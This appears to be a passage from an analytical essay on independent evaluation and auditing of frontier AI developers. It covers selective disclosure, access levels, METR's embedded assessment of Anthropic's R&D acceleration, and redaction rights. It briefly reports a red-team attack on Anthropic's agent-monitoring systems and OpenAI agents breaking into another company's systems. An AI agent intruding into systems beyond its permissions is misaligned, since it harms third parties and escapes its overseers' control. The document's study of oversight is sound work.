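| Use a fresh test set that the developer has never seen | Training on the test, or a favourable choice of prompts | Flaws that the new set doesn't cover |
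| Read the full internal report | Omitted results, and summaries that hide a near miss | Evidence that nobody wrote down |

An outside rerun is powerful because its result doesn't depend on how the developer got the first pass. An unsafe system that passed only as the best of twenty attempts will fail an independent rerun 95% of the time. A safe system is 18 times as likely as an unsafe one to pass the rerun, so a pass is evidence of safety even if the developer's result is ignored. This works only if the outsider has promised to report the result either way.

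An outsider who can't repeat every test can choose some at random after the developer has published. If four of 40 reported passes were lucky, a random sample of ten will include at least one of them 70% of the time. The outsider should expect some failures even if nothing is wrong. In ten reruns, a safe system that passes each test with probability 0.9 will fail one on average, and three or more only 7% of the time.

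In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish how much of a model evaluators can reach, how much they are told about it, and how long they have to test it. With black-box access, evaluators can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal numbers, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, which can make measurements less noisy. White-box access lets evaluators examine the whole model and retrain it. Charnock and colleagues argue that stable access to one version of a model lets outsiders repeat the developer's runs, which prevents the developer from disclosing only its best results.

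An evaluator with black-box access can rerun tests and try fresh test sets. Finding out how many times the developer tested the model requires records, which even white-box access to the model doesn't provide. The lowest of the paper's three proposed access levels combines black-box access with minimal information, so an evaluator at that level could find a flaw the developer had missed but would learn little about results the developer had left out.

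Records are only as reliable as the company that supplies them, and for now an auditor usually has to assume that a log is complete if it looks complete. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which differ in how much an auditor has to take on trust. They consider the first level the peak of current practice and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and they say that neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet.

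In a newer approach, the embedded assessment, evaluators work inside the company and get access to systems, staff and documents much as employees do. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first one, in March 2026, when a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The tester found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

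### METR's assessments of Anthropic

The fullest example so far concerns the speed of research. If AI systems greatly accelerate the development of their successors, a company has less time to test each new model. Anthropic's safety policy therefore sets a threshold for such acceleration, and the company assesses in its risk reports how close it is to that threshold.

In May 2026, METR (2026) had already judged that one of these reports, the February one, did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. One problem was a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR had not judged whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

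METR then got much more access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but used free access to Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it saw, including training metrics, the computing power used for each type of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model.

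METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, concludes that Anthropic's models were probably getting better at well-specified tasks at about double the earlier pace, measured over the 19 months to October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI.

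The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of models. Under other assumptions about task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A company that published only one estimate could have defended almost any figure in that range.

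Access to unreleased models also changed the result. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that ability jumped once, with no lasting change in pace. Adding internal models made that harder to argue and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Because companies choose which models to release, outsiders who plot a trend through public models are working from a selected sample, even if every published score is correct.

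### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's second document reviewed what Anthropic had told the public in August. The public risk report stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

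The public report therefore understated the acceleration without stating anything false. A reader who sees "not yet by a factor of 2" can't tell whether the estimate was 1.2 or 1.97. An estimate this uncertain also can't establish whether the true value is above or below 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models was low as of 15 July, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

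Nobody could have found this by rerunning a benchmark. It took someone who could put the private report beside the public one.

### What METR could not publish

Under the terms of the assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR reports that it could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because rival developers could use the confidential details to speed up their own work.

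METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which they seldom do with a system card. But they can't judge the missing evidence, and METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz especially regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers learn that METR saw nothing that would clearly stop the acceleration, but not how it reached that view.

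Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, has since asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

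Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and arguing that the case against publishing the report doesn't apply to showing it to a committee in private. Byrne is right to distinguish the two. Competitors would learn nothing from a confidential copy unless it leaked, so Anthropic would need to explain why it expects a leak or why the committee couldn't guard against one.

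### How outside evaluation can be selective

A developer usually decides who evaluates its models. In September 2026, Ruberry's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. Five weeks later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR. That access was unusually deep and METR's findings were not especially flattering, so Anthropic does not appear to have been looking for a lenient evaluator. But Anthropic still made the choice, and another company could use the same freedom to choose a lenient one.

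The developer can also limit the scope of an outside check. METR's study of acceleration relied on records and interviews, and according to Brinsa, METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. When METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, they could not query the model involved. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* adds that the investigators had six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to often unreliable AI agents.

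Evaluators often have even less time for tests before a release. Charnock and colleagues note in their paper on external access that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator that runs out of time may report that it found no serious flaw, and the developer can quote this accurately. Readers need to know how long the evaluator had and what it would have done with more time.

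The last limit is on publication, where terms have varied even among METR's own reviews. METR tested internal models at four companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It explained in a thread about the project that the companies could approve which non-public evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had less favourable terms for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, because they had agreed to them before Anthropic announced its new approach.

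| METR review | Main evidence | Developer's power over publication | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-company pilot, early 2026 | Internal models, their raw reasoning and company information | Approve any non-public evidence | None that mattered to the conclusions, except where noted |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto the review or redact any part | None |
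| Acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Internal data and interviews over eleven weeks | Redact any non-public information | A majority of the most informative evidence |

Anthropic had the most power over the October review but removed nothing from it. It removed the most from the November assessment, where METR had seen far more confidential material. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of how open a company has been.

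If a developer hired only one evaluator, its right to veto the report doesn't weaken a favourable report as evidence, because that report would have appeared with or without the veto. The veto does harm when it suppresses an unfavourable report, because readers don't know that a review took place. If the developer announced the review in advance, readers can treat a missing report as evidence that the system is unsafe. Suppose an evaluator clears a safe system with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.05, and the developer vetoes every unfavourable report. A missing report is then 9.5 times as likely if the system is unsafe (0.95) as if it is safe (0.1). In practice, reports also fail to appear for other reasons, such as delays, so the ratio would be lower.

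### Who should control what is published

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer would see each report first and have a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control, so the developer couldn't remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. The evaluator would also state whether any redaction mattered to the conclusions. If the developer refused a request for information, it would have to tell the evaluator why.

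METR's November assessment met several of these conditions but still left readers without most of the key evidence. Even a narrow right to redact can let a company withhold much of the evidence when that evidence consists of its research methods. As a partial solution, Brundage and colleagues propose publishing a redacted version and giving the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. They also want standard contract terms that prevent companies from seeking out lenient auditors, and disclosure of any financial ties.

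Developers have several reasons for wanting to limit outside evaluators' access. Some details would help criminals or competitors. An evaluator who works with several companies may unintentionally carry ideas between them. Even limited access to a model's internal numbers can expose secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator could use these numbers to work out the model's size and design. Companies also worry that evaluators will find something embarrassing or legally risky, and hosting them takes up staff time.

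Anthropic's argument about accelerating other developers is harder to assess than the rest. If rapid progress is dangerous, publishing methods that enable it could do real harm. But a company that cared only about its lead would want to redact the same material, and outsiders who can't see it can't tell the two motives apart.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra says an evaluator's verdict depends heavily on judgement because there are no settled methods yet for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. Publishing the evidence lets other scientists reach their own view and rival companies copy safety measures that work. It also exposes weak evaluators, which makes it harder for companies to get away with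 hiring overly friendly ones.

Brundage and colleagues put more trust in the model of financial auditing, in which experts examine confidential records and publish a conclusion that others can rely on. Cotra's objection is convincing for questions such as how much of Anthropic's acceleration is due to AI, where Brinsa reports that Anthropic's own staff had no consensus. It is weaker for how many times a developer ran a test. An auditor with good records could certify that a developer had started an evaluation once, on a given date, and had dropped no runs. This certification would reveal no research methods, and for the 300-request test it would settle whether the pass was worth 18 to 1 or 1.6 to 1.
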